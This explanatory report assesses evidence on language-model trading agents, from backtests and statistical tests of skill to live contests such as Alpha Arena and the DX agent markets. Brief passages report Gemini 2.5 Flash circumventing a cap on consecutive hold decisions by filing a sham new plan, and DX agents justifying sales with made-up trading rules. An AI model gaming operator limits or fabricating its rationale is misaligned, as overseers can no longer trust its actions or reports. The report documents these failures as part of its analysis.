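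In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) takes the KTD-FIN results as evidence that AI is still some way from improving stock picking. That is a fair reading of these ten models when they see only price data. But KTD-FIN leaves out news and company reports, and the ability to read them is much of a language model's advantage over older programs. Stronger models have also appeared since.

### Dates the model has never seen

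A simpler way to keep a model from relying on memory is to test it only on dates after its training cutoff. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 13 models, which traded shares of the 20 most heavily weighted companies in the Dow Jones index. Each agent started with $100,000 on March 3, 2025, and traded until June 30. Every morning it received prices, up to five recent news articles on each company and, on request, figures such as the dividend yield.

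Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them returned 0.4 percent. Eight of the 13 models earned more, and the best earned 2.5 percent, although Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat buying and holding. All 13 had smaller drawdowns than the buy-and-hold portfolio. Keeping part of the money in cash usually reduces drawdowns, so this isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

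The results varied a lot for reasons unrelated to skill. Each model ran three times, and GPT-OSS-120B's returns with 20 stocks had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across runs. Kimi-K2 earned 1.9 percent when choosing among 20 stocks but lost 4.6 percent with five and 0.5 percent with 30. Differences of one or two points between models therefore mean very little.

Testing only on data from after the training cutoff also limits the amount of data available. A model released this month may have only a few months of unseen history, and by the time several years have accumulated, people will be using newer models.

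### Longer periods and more stocks

Backtests can mislead even when the trader has no memory of the test period, because researchers can choose favorable stocks and dates. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reviewed earlier tests of language-model traders and found that many covered less than a year and fewer than ten stocks. One lasted three months and covered three stocks. Researchers also tended to choose companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which are famous partly because their shares rose so much.

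Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a testing system that covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later left the stock market. They first repeated a published test of FinMem, an agent that keeps a memory of past news and trades. Its developers had reported a 61.8 percent gain from trading Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, when Tesla's shares fell 20.5 percent. In the repeat, FinMem gained 19.9 percent with the model GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 percent with GPT-4o. Both results beat holding the shares. On Amazon, FinMem gained 2.8 percent with GPT-4o-mini but lost 20.1 percent with GPT-4o.

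Over longer periods and with stocks chosen at random from the S&P 500's members at the time, FinMem lost 0.1 percent a year and another agent, FinAgent, gained 4.5 percent. Holding the same stocks earned 6.7 percent. When a rule selected stocks that had recently done well, FinAgent earned 14.0 percent a year, while holding them earned 9.9 percent. However, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for holding. Li and colleagues found that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

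FINSABER controls which documents the agents see, but it can't erase what their models learned in training, and most of the test period came before that training ended. If memory helped the agents, their skill was even worse than these results suggest. But the models date from 2024, so this is much better evidence about how researchers had exaggerated early results than about what current models can do.

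### JPMorgan's simulation

In July 2026, strategists at the bank JPMorgan published their first test of AI agents that decide how to divide money among assets. The agents used OpenAI and Anthropic models to classify economic conditions, for example as stagflation, and then adjusted their portfolios, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*. All eight agents beat the bank's rule-based system and the traditional mix of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds, PYMNTS reported in *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). The best one earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 mix over 20 years, with lower volatility, as 李 reported in *AI基金经理更厉害？* (in Chinese).

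The strategists warned against treating this as proof that AI can consistently beat the market. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) notes that they could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. Remembering a single crash could account for most of the gain, and the ordinary text used to train models includes accounts of the 2008 crash. That year, large American stocks lost 37 percent while high-quality bonds gained about 5 percent. An agent that moved a fifth of its portfolio from stocks to bonds for 2008 alone would have added about 8 percentage points to its return that year, or 0.4 points a year over two decades.

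Even if the 0.7 points came entirely from skill, they would add only $70 a year to the income from a $10,000 bankroll.

A simulation without this kind of memory could still be unrealistic. Stanford's business school describes an "AI analyst" that adjusted mutual funds' portfolios using only public information from 1990 to 2020. It beat 93 percent of the human managers, adding an average of $17.1 million per fund each quarter, compared with the $2.8 million of alpha the managers had produced. This is strong evidence that professionals missed profits available from public information. But nobody had such a tool in 1990, and competition would have removed much of the profit if many investors had used it.

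### A winning account that made no use of its model

Paper trading avoids look-ahead bias because nobody knows the outcome yet. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they designed, in which two language-model analysts assess company news and the economy, and a program combines their reports into a portfolio. They report that the system's paper account gained 34.5 percent between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent.

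During those months, however, the account ran entirely on the fixed rules that the system uses when it can't get an answer from a model. The rules ranked about 160 stocks by how much they had risen over the past one and three months and aimed to hold the top ten. The results are therefore modest evidence that software can make money with a simple momentum strategy, at considerable risk, but no evidence that a language model can trade. At one point the account had fallen 26.8 percent from its peak, compared with 6.3 percent for the index fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's.

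Jia and colleagues later asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, what it would have advised on each of 119 days, then simulated the portfolio with and without its advice. The three versions returned between 55.5 and 58.7 percent, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The most profitable version let the model decide how much cash to hold, but the model set it at 5 percent on almost every date, and a rule that always held 5 percent did about as well. The model's news scores correctly predicted the direction of the next day's price move 49.4 percent of the time, while always guessing that the price would rise was right more than 51 percent of the time.

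Their simulation also earned 25.8 percentage points more than the real paper-trading account over the same dates, partly because the account made no trades for 17 days in the spring and held on to some old positions. While building the simulation, Jia and colleagues found and fixed an error that had revealed future values of the VIX, a measure of expected market volatility. Software bugs like this can give a trading agent information about the future even if its model has none.

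### How many years of results it takes

A record without any look-ahead bias could still be luck. The usual test compares the average return with how much that average could vary by chance. If μ is again the average yearly return above the risk-free rate and σ the yearly volatility, the average has a standard error of σ ÷ √T after T years. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

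t = μ ÷ (σ ÷ √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A trader with no skill has about a 2 percent chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be excellent for most investors, needs about four years to have a roughly even chance of reaching it. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it takes 16 years to have the same chance.

The table shows the t-statistic that a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 could expect from tests of different lengths.

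| Length of test | Years | Expected t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| A 17-day contest | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| StockBench | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Jia and colleagues' paper account | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| KTD-FIN | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| JPMorgan's simulation | 20 | 4.5 |

The same formula can test whether a trader beat an index when it is applied to the difference between their returns. For Qwen3.6-Plus in KTD-FIN, the average difference divided by its volatility was 0.48 a year. Over 2.2 years, that gives a t-statistic of only 0.7, so the model's gain of 85.3 percent against the index's 36.9 percent could easily have been luck, even before considering the source of the gain.

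Twenty years is long enough to detect a large advantage, but the advantage in JPMorgan's test was small. If the yearly gap between the best agent and the 60/40 portfolio had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an average gap of 0.7 points would have a t-statistic of about 1.0. All eight agents beat the portfolio, but this adds little evidence because agents that run on similar models and make similar decisions are close to being one agent tested eight times.

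Some strategies can produce statistical evidence of skill much sooner. The median high-frequency firm in the futures study by Baron and colleagues had a Sharpe ratio of 4.5, high enough to reach a t-statistic of 2 in about ten weeks. An agent that makes thousands of small, independent trades, as in arbitrage, could also learn fairly quickly whether it has an edge.

### The best of many

A t-statistic of 2 is much weaker evidence of skill if someone picked the record from a large group. Suppose 100 traders with no skill trade for one year with 20 percent volatility and earn the risk-free rate on average. There is a 90 percent chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2, and the best of them will typically beat the risk-free rate by about 50 percentage points, for a Sharpe ratio of 2.5. People who saw only that trader's record would think it had less than a 1 percent chance of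 being luck, even though the trader's expected return in the second year is still only the risk-free rate.

The typical best result rises with the number of traders, though more and more slowly.

| Traders without skill | Typical best Sharpe ratio after one year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Someone who tries ten models with five prompts on four groups of stocks has run 200 backtests and can publish the best, which may have done well by luck. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. An agent that designs its own strategies could run thousands of backtests overnight, and its best result could be misleading for the same reason.

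In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio. It starts by estimating the best Sharpe ratio that luck would be expected to produce in N attempts:

luck's best = s × [0.42 × z(1 − 1 ÷ N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1 ÷ (2.72 × N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the attempts, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 one-year attempts without skill, s is about 1 and luck's best is about 2.5. The correction then measures how far the actual record exceeds that level:

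deflated Sharpe ratio ≈ Φ[(Sharpe ratio − luck's best) × √T]

Φ converts the result into a probability. A value of 0.5 means the record is only as good as expected from luck, and a common requirement is at least 0.95. The full formula also lowers the value for strategies that have occasional large losses, because their Sharpe ratios can look excellent until such a loss occurs.

Suppose an agent has a Sharpe ratio of 3 after one year. The probability is above 0.99 if it was the only attempt, but about 0.68 if it was the best of 100. After four years, the Sharpe ratios of traders without skill would vary only half as much, and the best of 100 would be about 1.3, so a ratio of 3 would be convincing even as the best of 100 attempts.

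The calculation depends on counting every attempt, including unpublished ones. It also assumes the attempts are independent, so 100 slightly different versions of the same strategy should count as far fewer. In KTD-FIN, the best of ten models without skill would typically have a t-statistic of about 1.5 against the index, and Qwen's was less than half that.

### What a convincing test must include

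- **Decisions made before anyone knew the outcome.** The agent should trade live or on dates after its model's training ended, with a record of every order at the time.
- **Enough evidence to rule out luck.** At a Sharpe ratio of 1 that means at least four years. A strategy with a higher ratio needs less time.
- **A full count of attempts.** The researchers should report every model, prompt and strategy they tried, including those they abandoned, and run the final version several times.
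- **A fair comparison.** The agent should beat a portfolio with similar risk and style, as well as a simple rule that uses no language model.
- **Proof that the model made the decisions.** The records should separate its choices from those of fallback rules or people.
- **All the costs.** Returns should be after spreads, slippage and fees, with the bills for model calls, data and servers listed alongside them.

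## Live contests between language models since 2025

Live contests avoid look-ahead bias. The organizers also name the models in advance, start every account at the same time and publish the losers' results along with the winners'. Startups and universities have run more than ten such contests since 2025, though few have used real money.

### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American startup Nof1. On October 18, 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade for 17 days without human help. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. They used Hyperliquid, an on-chain exchange where outsiders can check the trades.

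Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that the harness sent each model the same instructions every two or three minutes, along with recent prices, trading volumes, chart indicators and the model's current positions. The model could bet on a rise or a fall, hold a position or close one. For each new position it chose the size, the leverage, a price at which to take profits and a stop-loss, which closes the position automatically to limit the loss. It also gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. The models received no news, could not search the web or run code, and had no history of their earlier decisions.

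In one trade on October 19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. It set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss at $106,361, so it could gain about $1,840 or lose about $1,030 before fees. If bitcoin's price had moved at random, it would have reached the target first about 36 percent of the time, just often enough to break even. Claude reviewed the position 443 times over nearly 16 hours and held it each time, until the price reached the target. The account was up about 23 percent just before then, but it ended the contest down 31 percent.

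The table shows the final results, with trade counts where Nof1's results have been reported in that detail.

| Model | Return | Profit or loss | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +$2,232 | 43 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +$489 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −$3,081 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −$4,531 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −$5,671 | 238 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −$6,267 | – |

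These figures come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026, in Chinese). The six accounts lost an average of 28 percent. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives somewhat different balances, shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. In those balances, Gemini is ahead of Grok but the order is otherwise the same, and the average loss is about 30 percent.

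The result depended heavily on the end date. Protos reported that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by October 27. A week later, Qwen had lost about two-fifths of that balance and DeepSeek nearly half.

Even the gains at the peak could have been luck. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency. About 10 percent of the random traders did as well as the best model had done by the middle of the contest. With six independent random traders, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will do that well.

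Qwen's $2,232 profit also leaves out the cost of running the model. If Qwen made reviews as often as Claude did, 17 days of trading would take about 11,500 calls. Barton and colleagues measured a cost of 2 cents per decision for an inexpensive model and 49 cents for an expensive one. At those rates, the calls would cost about $230 with the inexpensive model and about $5,600, more than Qwen's profit, with the expensive one.

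### A second contest with four sets of rules

Nof1 ran a second contest, called season 1.5, from November 20 to early December 2025. Eight models traded contracts that tracked the Nasdaq-100 index and six technology companies, including Nvidia and Tesla. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported at the launch that each model had four separate accounts of $10,000, for a total of $320,000 across all eight models.

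The accounts followed different rules. One was a baseline, one required strict stop-losses, one let the model see its rivals' balances and rankings, and one loosened the limits on leverage. Comparing them could show whether a model's results came from its own tendencies or its instructions.

Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and the 32 together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished. Grok 4.20 did best, and Sina puts its return at 34.6 percent in the account where it could see its rivals and 12.1 percent across all four of its accounts. The other three therefore averaged about 4.6 percent, so someone who saw only the best of the 32 results would greatly overestimate what Grok could earn.

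Grok placed 158 trades in its best account, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same rules. At $4 a trade, the cost of buying and selling $1,000 of a token in the earlier example, Grok would have paid $632 and Qwen $5,672, more than half its starting balance. Yet Qwen had made only 43 trades when it won the first season, so an owner evidently could not rely on it to keep trading as rarely as it did in October.

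Season two had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 plans to let models search the web, reason for longer and take several steps before each decision. It also plans to run a longer contest, test its own models and compare results with simple strategies such as buying and holding.

### Shares, currencies and prediction markets

Yu and colleagues ran their LiveTradeBench test from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each of the 21 models managed two simulated portfolios, one of 15 large American stocks and one of 10 Polymarket contracts. The models read the latest prices and news and decided what share of the money to put in each asset or keep in cash. They could not borrow or sell short.

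All 21 stock portfolios made money, with returns between 1.8 and 6.3 percent. But the S&P 500 rose roughly 5 percent over the same period, and only four models earned more than that. On Polymarket, four models made money and the median model lost 22 percent. Yu and colleagues did not subtract trading costs, so these losses came entirely from the models' choices. Because the models all bet on the same ten contracts, their results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent tests would be.

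*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models more freedom to do research. The models could look up prices, search the web, read financial news and do calculations before trading in a simulated account. They traded American and Chinese stocks from October 1 to November 7, 2025, and ten cryptocurrencies from November 1 to 14. The table compares their returns with those of an index or fund for each market.

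| Model | US stocks | Chinese stocks | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.6% | +1.3% | −14.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | +8.4% | −1.2% | −12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.1% | +0.8% | −15.3% |
| GPT-5 | +1.6% | −3.5% | −16.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.4% | −3.9% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1% | −1.5% | −18.6% |
| Market benchmark | +1.9% | +1.7% | −14.3% |

Three models beat the benchmark in the United States, none did in China and one did in crypto. MiniMax's lead of 7.7 percentage points over the American benchmark could be luck, though it is large for five weeks. If the difference between their returns had a yearly volatility of 20 percent, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 6.5 points in that time, and the best of six models is likely to have been luckier than most.

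In the trading logs, research sometimes appeared to help. On October 10, when American stocks fell sharply, DeepSeek found news of a threat of large tariffs on Chinese goods. It cut its technology holdings from about 99 percent of the portfolio to 70 percent, bought shares in food and electricity companies, and kept 17 percent in cash. Two weeks later, in the Chinese market, it relied on a single news report without checking it, kept its holdings in banks and energy companies, and missed a rally.

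*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Agent Market Arena, which compared several agent designs, each running on several models, in both stocks and crypto. An agent's design affected its results more than the model did. AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets* notes that the accounts used pretend money and paid no transaction costs, which makes designs that trade often look better than they should.

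The University of Hong Kong's business school tested newer models in a contest called Agentic Trader, which began in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded major currencies, precious metals and the S&P 500 for six weeks. They had the same tools and leverage settings, and nobody told them what strategy to use. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes live market data but mentions no broker or real deposits, so the money was probably simulated.

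Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9 percent, and Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite also made money. GPT-5.4 and a GLM model roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4.6 and a MiniMax model lost substantial amounts. DeepSeek V3.2 lost the most, 15.1 percent. With real money, Qwen would have gained about $9,900, nearly ten times the $1,008 it costs to run an agent for six weeks at a dollar an hour. DeepSeek would have lost $15,100 before paying for any computation.

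In late November 2025, the company Rallies AI started the contest that produced the most profitable account in any of these contests. Eight models each began with $100,000 to trade stocks. According to Aigazine, four had beaten the S&P 500 by the end of January; Grok 4 was first at 8.2 percent, and GPT-5.2 was in the bottom half. Value the Markets' *AI Models Compete in Stock Picking Contest with Surprising Outcomes* later reported that ChatGPT's account was worth about $172,400, while the index had gained 11.3 percent since the start.

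A profit of $72,400 would pay for more than eight years of running an agent at a dollar an hour. But gains that large within months usually come from a few concentrated bets on volatile shares, which can lose money just as quickly. Anyone who picked a model by its January results would also have chosen Grok over ChatGPT.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of these contests. ThinkAdvisor reports that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. It is unsurprising that some models profited, because if eight models each have an independent 25 percent chance of making a profit, at least one will do so in about nine contests out of ten.

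The medians are more informative. If the median model had an even chance of making money in each contest, it would make money in two or fewer of the 11 contests only about 3 percent of the time. The contests overlapped, so this calculation overstates the evidence, but bad luck probably doesn't fully explain the results.

### Trading too often and betting too much

When Nof1 was developing Alpha Arena, the models kept taking small gains that did not cover their trading fees. Nof1 changed the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades, introduced leverage, and told models to take bigger positions when they were more confident. This reduced the fees but made the size of each bet much more important.

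The models' confidence scores were a poor basis for choosing position size. Nof1 found that the scores seemed unrelated to trading results. Qwen regularly reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Qwen also took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's.

The number of trades is an incomplete measure of overtrading. In the first season, Gemini made more than five times as many trades as Qwen but paid less in fees ($1,331 versus $1,654). Fees accounted for less than a quarter of Gemini's loss. Most of the rest came from betting in the wrong direction with borrowed money.

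Trading less did not guarantee a profit in Agentic Trader either. The three most profitable models each made between 500 and 800 trades, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which was not among them, made only about 200. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000, and DeepSeek and Claude had some of the largest losses.

Leverage can make even a good forecaster lose money. Near the end of its bitcoin trade, Claude held open positions totaling about $91,000, or 7.4 times the value of its account. By the growth formula used earlier, if an agent always held that much leverage in assets with 60 percent volatility, those assets would have to return more than 130 percent a year to keep its typical bankroll from shrinking.

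A test that people often cite as a success for AI traders illustrates the same problem. Hong's article about Scalable Capital reported that Claude had beaten human traders 76 percent of the time. The figure comes from the American investment firm Elm Wealth, not the bank, and the test involved no live trading.

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game in which players see an old front page of the *Wall Street Journal* one day before its publication and bet on whether American stocks and government bonds will rise or fall that day. Each game has 15 front pages, one for each year from 2008 to 2022, and players start with $1 million in play money. In about 200 sessions against visitors to the firm's website, Claude finished with more money 76 percent of the time, ChatGPT 63 percent, Grok 51 percent and Gemini 43 percent.

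The test gave access to the next day's newspaper, which no real trader has. The human opponents were also weak. They used average leverage of 30 times, and about a fifth of them went bust, a result Claude could have beaten by not betting.

Claude predicted the direction correctly 61 percent of the time, about as often as five professional traders who had played the game. But every game used the same 30 questions, and someone guessing at random would get at least 18 of them right about 18 percent of the time. The models may also have learned in training what the markets did on those days. Elm Wealth told them not to use that information and monitored the reasoning of every model except Grok. This makes deliberate use less likely, but the information may still have influenced their predictions.

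Elm Wealth's main criticism was that all four models bet too much. A stronger version of Gemini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained an average of 8.3 percent a round, with a standard deviation of 53.3 percent. Subtracting half the variance gives its approximate growth per round:

0.083 − 0.533² ÷ 2 = −0.059

At a loss of about 6 percent a round, a typical player would lose around 60 percent of its money over 15 rounds. Gemini lost an average of 47 percent, even though its average bet made money.

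Poor bet sizing seems easier to fix than poor forecasting. All four models explained the Kelly criterion well when Elm Wealth asked them to bet on a biased coin, but they didn't apply it to markets. When the firm gave them its book on investment sizing, Gemini reduced its bets and finished with an average gain of 30 percent, although its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than before. An ordinary program in the harness could also calculate the size of each position, so the model would only have to estimate the likely return and risk.

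### Why better models did not reliably earn more

Models that received identical information often made different trades. In Alpha Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Claude and Qwen usually held one or two positions at a time, while some others held positions in almost all six coins. An operator who switches models may therefore get a different strategy even if the instructions stay the same.

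Small changes to the instructions also affected the models' behavior. In an early version, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite notes explaining the order. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. Another version allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by submitting a new trading plan just so it could start holding again.

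Models that scored higher on general tests did not consistently earn higher returns. Yu and colleagues compared trading results with scores on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The correlation was 0.05 for stock returns, or almost no relationship, and −0.38 for Polymarket. The negative correlation suggests that higher-ranked models did worse on Polymarket, but with 21 models it could be chance. HKU Business School also found that its trading results did not match its earlier rankings of models' reasoning. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes another contest with simulated money, reports a similar gap between financial knowledge and trading performance.

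The correlation between trading results and general ability could be close to zero even if better models were somewhat better traders, because chance affects the results so much. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst stock portfolios in LiveTradeBench was only 4.5 points.

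Results from different contests also contradict one another. Qwen3-Max finished first and GPT-5 last in Alpha Arena's first season. In AI-Trader, which covered some of the same weeks, GPT-5 beat Qwen3-Max in all three markets. DeepSeek v3.1 was more consistent. It placed second in Alpha Arena and in AI-Trader's American market, and first in AI-Trader's crypto market. But its successor, DeepSeek V3.2, finished last in Agentic Trader.

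Some evidence suggests that the models' decisions were better than random. Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each model had acted on its decisions several days late. The delay lowered Polymarket returns by about 2 percent but made almost no difference to stock returns. The models therefore probably benefited from current news, but too little to make most of the Polymarket portfolios profitable.

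### What the contests may have missed

Most of these contests lasted between two and ten weeks, which is far too short to identify any but the most exceptional traders. They are more useful for identifying reckless ones, since an account can lose 60 percent in two weeks. But poor results from six models over two weeks do not prove that the next version would lose money.

Many organizers also restricted what the models could do. Azhang said language models don't handle long series of numbers well, but Nof1 gave them only that kind of data in the first season. He thinks the models need better data and a sophisticated harness to have any chance of making money. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have its research and faster execution.

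A self-funding agent could not afford a hedge fund's data, but it could write a trading program and leave it to run, or look for mispriced contracts in small markets. These contests didn't allow or encourage those approaches. They mostly asked models to predict the prices of assets such as bitcoin and Nvidia shares, where competition is strongest. Their results are good evidence against giving a model a brokerage account and a general instruction to make money, but much weaker evidence against agents that look for an edge elsewhere.

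Models seem to perform better on some narrower financial tasks. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and transcripts of calls with investors, then asks them to predict earnings. ChatGPT predicted the direction correctly 68 percent of the time in the last quarter of 2025, and the firm's head, Doug Clinton, said that models tended to improve with each release. An agent might profit by trading on such predictions, but only if share prices did not already reflect them.

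The models in these contests are also no longer the best available. Alpha Arena, LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader used models from 2025 or earlier, and Agentic Trader used models from around the start of 2026. *LiveMACE* (2026), a live test published in October, cites models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February and March. None of these contests has published results for Claude Fable 5.2 or other models from late 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in reading data and following a plan, but other traders could use them too.

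Another objection is that successful traders would not enter a public contest. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that anyone who found a profitable strategy would earn more by using it than by gaining followers on social media, and that publishing it would invite others to copy it. He considers the public results so far indistinguishable from chance.

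Izydorczyk adds that many practical techniques used by professional trading firms have never been published, so a coding agent may not know them unless its user does. This makes an independent agent less likely to succeed, but newcomers sometimes adopt methods that established firms are slow to accept. For example, funds with few technical staff used unconventional data sooner than quantitative funds did, partly because they ignored flaws that didn't fit the quantitative funds' existing methods.

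Secrecy can't explain the losses in these contests, because the organizers published the results of losing models too. But people with profitable agents elsewhere may keep them secret, so the contests can't show how many such agents exist. Public blockchain records show which accounts are profitable but not whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent controls them. Some of the 823 Polymarket accounts that made more than $100,000 could already belong to agents. However, people whose agents lose money in private also have little reason to publish their results, so a lack of public successes is not evidence of secret ones.

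## Agents that traded for weeks or months with users' money

The contests between models each involved only a few dozen accounts. The DX Research Group, which measured what agents' decisions cost, has let thousands of people set up their own trading agents and has published what happened to the money.

### 3,505 agents in a closed market

From February 26 to March 18, 2026, the group ran DX Terminal Pro, a market in twelve memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend on attention. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Each user deposited ether in a vault, a blockchain account that only the user's agent could trade with. The user set five sliders, including trade size and appetite for risk, and could add written instructions, but couldn't choose individual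 trades. About every five minutes, the harness sent each agent the latest prices and its own portfolio, and the agent had to buy, sell or do nothing. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B.

The median vault ended with 49 percent of its starting value, and 16.2 percent of vaults made a profit. Users as a group withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they had deposited, or 92 percent, which is much better than the median suggests. Large vaults may have lost a smaller share of their value than small ones, or a few big winners may have taken much of what the others lost.

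Each trade incurred a 2.3 percent fee. An agent that put its whole balance through 30 trades would lose half of it to fees even if prices never moved. Most agents probably traded less than that. Total trading was about $20 million, so fees came to about $460,000, or an average of $131 per vault. At $2,000 per ether, the average deposit was about $2,800, and fees took roughly 5 percent of it. Unless small vaults traded far more for their size than large ones, most of the typical loss came from buying tokens that then fell in price.

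Only agents could trade these tokens, so one agent's profit came mostly from other agents' losses. The share of agents that profited is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would have done in an open market.

The agents also worsened one another's prices by rushing into and out of the same tokens, because the last to buy in a rush pays the most and the last to sell gets the least. The rush into a token called FEET on March 1 reached 441 purchases a minute. The agents could not communicate, but each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the next agent saw. In the largest rush out of a token called POOPCOIN, agents made 438 sales, with a median of 9.5 seconds between them.

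Small changes to the agents' instructions had large effects. In tests before the launch, agents mentioned the 2.3 percent fee in 3 percent of their explanations when the sentence about it was in the eighth paragraph of the instructions, and in 74 percent after the group moved it to the first paragraph. Agents also justified 57 percent of their sales with trading rules they had made up. New wording cut this to 3 percent in testing, but fabrications still appeared in 13.3 percent of trades early in live trading and 6.1 percent three weeks later.

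Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as owners who only asked their agent to outperform. Among 87 owners who set the sliders and strategies but never chatted with their agent, 41 percent made a profit. Owners were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Perpetual futures on Hyperliquid

The group's next system, DXAP, opened on June 8, 2026, and its published record runs to August 15. Users' agents traded about 100 perpetual futures at live prices from the Hyperliquid exchange, mostly in paper accounts that started with $10,000. Six users also traded with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Around 100 agents were active at a time, nearly all using the inexpensive model qwen3.7-plus.

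By July 26 the agents had lost $217,000 at a standard fee of 5.5 basis points per order. Without fees they would still have lost $148,000. No user was ahead when the group checked on July 12.

Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with ordinary Hyperliquid traders in the days up to August 15.

| | Agents | Retail sample |
|---|---|---|
| Positions closed at a profit (four days) | 41% | 50% |
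| Median return per position (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time held (four days) | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of bets on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |

The comparison probably makes the agents look worse than they were. The retail traders came from Hyperliquid's leaderboard, which probably includes more successful people than a random sample would. The comparison also covered only four days, and because the agents bet on rising prices more often, a few days of falling prices would have hurt them more. The loss over seven weeks is stronger evidence that they traded badly.

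### Where the money went

Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 positions that the agents closed between June 8 and July 24. They sorted the positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving in the 24 hours before the agent opened each one.

| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5× | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
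| 0.49% | 5× | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5× | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5× | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Prices in the most volatile group of markets moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest group. To take the same risk in both, an agent that used 5× leverage in the calmest markets would have needed to use about 0.9× in the most volatile ones. Under the Kelly formula, the agent would have cut leverage even further, by a factor of about 32 if the expected return was the same. But the agents kept the same leverage in volatile markets and tended to take larger positions. They also ignored volatility when placing stop-losses, so ordinary price swings could close a position in a volatile market.

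Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74 percent of the gross losses. Agents that followed recent price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum held about 11 percent of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Nearly one in five of their positions was liquidated. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

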